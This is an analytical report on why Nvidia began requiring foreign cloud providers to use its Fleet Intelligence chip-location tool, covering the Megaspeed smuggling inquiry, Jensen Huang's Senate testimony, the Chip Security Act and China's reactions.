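A smaller Chinese business gives Nvidia less reason to resist tracking, but the timing suggests that this was not the main reason it changed its position. Reber published his objections in August 2025, when Nvidia was selling almost no H20s in China. The company required foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence in November 2026, after sales to China had begun to recover. If current sales had determined its position, Nvidia would have resisted less in 2025 and more in 2026.

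Expected sales in China fit the timing better. In the summer of 2025, Washington had just reopened the Chinese market, and Nvidia had ordered 300,000 more H20s and needed to persuade Chinese regulators that the chip was safe. By late 2026, it was clear that Beijing would let in limited numbers of foreign chips while Chinese companies built their own, so a strong denial that Nvidia could track its chips would no longer have won many orders.

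Nvidia still wants to sell chips in China. Huang told reporters in December 2025 that American companies should offer "the most competitive chips we can to the Chinese market", according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales*. A year later he told Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, that older generations of American chips should be able to compete abroad if the government permitted the sales. Britt called that position "totally unacceptable".

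BIS's November 2026 rule extended licensing to most advanced chip sales in five more countries, so a company that refused to help find smuggled chips would risk losing business there too. The rule gave Washington more power over Nvidia's foreign sales just as Beijing's power over them was shrinking, and this probably did more to change Nvidia's position than the lost Chinese revenue did.

### The Megaspeed inquiry

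Megaspeed, a Singaporean neocloud that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, is the main test of whether Nvidia can account for what it sells. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, told the Senate hearing that Megaspeed had been an obscure offshoot of a Chinese gaming company before its imports rose sharply in 2023. He cited a Bloomberg estimate that it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware.

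Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Mollman reports that Huang told senators the decision followed inspections of Megaspeed's data centres, where Nvidia got the impression that staff "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Fleet Intelligence was not yet public, but if Nvidia had required Megaspeed to enrol each chip within a month of delivery, it would have known how many were missing before anyone visited.

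In October 2026 Huang said that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's installations and counted every chip. *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) transcribes his explanation at the hearing. He said Nvidia's staff had visited data centres, compared the machines there with the company's shipping records, and found no evidence to support the claims of diversion.

Van Hollen then asked whether Nvidia had also checked Megaspeed's affiliates. Huang replied that the company was learning about them from the press and did not yet know all of them. He also said Nvidia had reached no conclusion about reports of Blackwell chips in China. His answers make the October count less reassuring, because inspectors can count machines only in buildings they know about, and smugglers can move machines between visits. Warren, the senior Democrat on the committee, said press reports had since placed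 Megaspeed chips at a data-centre project in Shanghai.

A simultaneous check of every chip would be a stronger test. Using the serial numbers of all the chips shipped to Megaspeed, Nvidia could ask Megaspeed's owner to have each one produce a signed reply on the same day, with servers in Singapore timing the replies. Chips that were switched off would still need a visit, and attestation would have to cover Megaspeed's older models. But nobody could count the same machine twice, and Nvidia could see which chips were missing without a complete list of affiliates.

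The inquiry also concerns what Nvidia knew. According to Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, Huang's defence is that the company did not know about diversion. Gioino also reports that a Republican senator has demanded Commerce Department letters that would show what officials told Nvidia. Nick Patience, a technology commentator who watched the whole hearing, wrote on Substack that Huang repeatedly could not recall when he had learned that Megaspeed was on Nvidia's list of companies it would not sell to.

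None of this proves that Megaspeed sent chips to China or that Nvidia helped. A Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The department's investigation of Megaspeed is separate, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

### From resignation to a tracking requirement

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026. Mollman and Feldman report that US intelligence officials are said to suspect Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive with whom he had a personal relationship, of links to Chinese intelligence, an unproven allegation that he says he did not believe.

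The board brought Huang back on 23 November. It said input from senior US officials had given it confidence that his return posed no national security risk, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). An independent investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him would continue. Huang later told senators that President Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job.

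His position still depended on convincing Congress that Nvidia took smuggling seriously. A week after his return, Nvidia announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement and a search for a chief compliance officer, who would report to both Huang and the board. It also had its chief security officer, Reber's role when he wrote his blog post, report directly to Huang. The board has set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls.

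Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) reports that the scandal also revived several chip bills, including the one on location tracking. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything Congress put in the defence bill, because he wanted the military spending in it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%. Congressional leaders had by then agreed to include three of them in the defence bill.

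Warren told the hearing that Nvidia had defeated similar efforts before, when Huang lobbied hard to remove chip provisions from the previous year's defence bill. In an earlier statement published by the Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators*, she criticised him for lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips.

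By 30 November 2026 Nvidia had become more cooperative. It said it trusted Congress, working with the administration, to decide which chips companies could export to countries of concern and how many, and that it had always supported giving American and allied customers the first and best access to leading chips. The statement was about accepting limits on exports to China, which is different from accepting a legal duty to track chips in Malaysia.

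Political pressure explains Nvidia's decision to require the tracking software better than it explains the software itself, which the company had already offered for a year as an option. Patience thinks Nvidia's actions show how quickly political pressure reaches the industry. The dates support a link to the scandal, since Nvidia announced the requirement one week after Huang's return and three days before his testimony. But BIS had also published its new licensing rule on 16 November, which gave Nvidia a commercial reason to help its foreign customers prove where their chips were.

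That pressure is likely to continue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to appear on 17 December before the same committee, which has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't. Patience notes that Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised vigorous oversight.

### From "no evidence" to "I do believe"

Huang made his "no evidence" statement in May 2025, the same month Cotton and Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* presented the bill as a demand that he prove his claim. That claim was already hard to defend, because The Information had reported five months earlier how smugglers copied serial numbers to deceive inspectors.

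In March 2026 prosecutors brought the Super Micro charges. The next week Warren and Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, asked Lutnick to investigate whether Huang's remarks had misled officials and influenced their decision to license chip sales to China, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). That possibility gave the government another reason to care whether his remarks were true.

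In October, Nvidia was still calling the known smuggling "insignificant". On 1 December, House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours, and he admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Two days later, Senator Tim Scott asked him in public whether smuggling was taking place. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he answered.

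Warren accused Huang of lying about this before. He replied that "it was not a lie", because he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips. But his claim in 2025 was broader. He said then that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion by anyone.

He may have meant that Nvidia itself had found no evidence. If so, the statement was worth little, because Nvidia can't see the end of its supply chain and would find little evidence of smuggling there even if there were a great deal of it. Huang told the committee that the leaks occur further down the supply chain. When Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang said that the users were not his customers and that knowing who they were was "a real problem".

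His testimony therefore supports the main factual argument for location checks, that smugglers are getting chips to China through a supply chain Nvidia can't see. It does not settle whether Congress should require the checks or how well they would work.

That evening, Banks said there was a "good chance" that Huang had lied to the Senate and told CNN that he saw "inconsistencies" in the testimony, according to *GOP Sen. Jim Banks says 'good chance' Jensen Huang lied to Senate* (Parks, 2026). No investigation has found that Huang lied.

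### What Huang said about the Chip Security Act

Huang says in his written statement (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026) that Nvidia has deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He calls for industry and government to work together and promises to share information. He also says that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully. He does not mention the Chip Security Act.

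The last point commits Nvidia to obeying the Act if it becomes law. In the statement, Nvidia doesn't endorse the Act or take a position on whether the law should require location checks. Partnership could mean a legal mandate, or that Nvidia keeps running its own tool and shares the results with BIS.

Scott pressed Huang to go further. He named three senators on the committee, Banks, Dave McCormick and Pete Ricketts, whose export-control bills he thought belonged in the defence bill. He hoped Huang would be "full throated" in supporting some of the coming legislation, according to Decoding Fox News. In his opening statement, Scott had already asked whether companies like Nvidia could be trusted "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

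Banks was talking about his own bill when he said that Huang was now "for it." Huang could support that bill and still oppose the Chip Security Act, so the remark does not show that Nvidia had accepted compulsory location checks.

Nvidia's actions have changed more clearly than its position on the bill. It has required foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, so it would have difficulty arguing that checking locations is impossible or that customers must always be free to decline. It could still argue that a legal mandate would be too rigid or would cover customers who pose little risk.

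### How China has responded

China's strongest recent objections have been to the American rule on remote access. On 17 November Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called it economic coercion and said it interfered with trade between China and other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry said what the countermeasures might be.

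Chinese officials said less about Huang's admission. On 3 December a reporter asked Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, about lawmakers' accounts of his closed-door interview. She said she did not know the details but China's position on American chip controls was consistent, according to Sina News. Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026) reports that she had given almost the same answer three weeks earlier about a Chinese university's reported purchase of H200s. On 4 December Beijing responded to the Senate testimony by objecting to technology being treated as a security issue, according to an Indonesian report, Jawa Pos' *Pemerintah Tiongkok Respons Kesaksian Jensen Huang, Tolak Isu Teknologi Jadi Keamanan* (2026).

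These responses concern American export policy, not Nvidia's decision to make foreign neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence. That emphasis would make sense, because the remote-access rule could stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they need, while the software requirement mainly affects the foreign companies that own the chips.

But Chinese companies that rent those chips could still be affected. If Alibaba trained a model on Malaysian servers that ran Fleet Intelligence, and Nvidia knew which servers Alibaba was renting, Nvidia could tell from the telemetry when the training began. The CAC summoned Nvidia in 2025 over a tracking feature that nobody had shown to exist, so the agency would have a stronger reason to object to this one.
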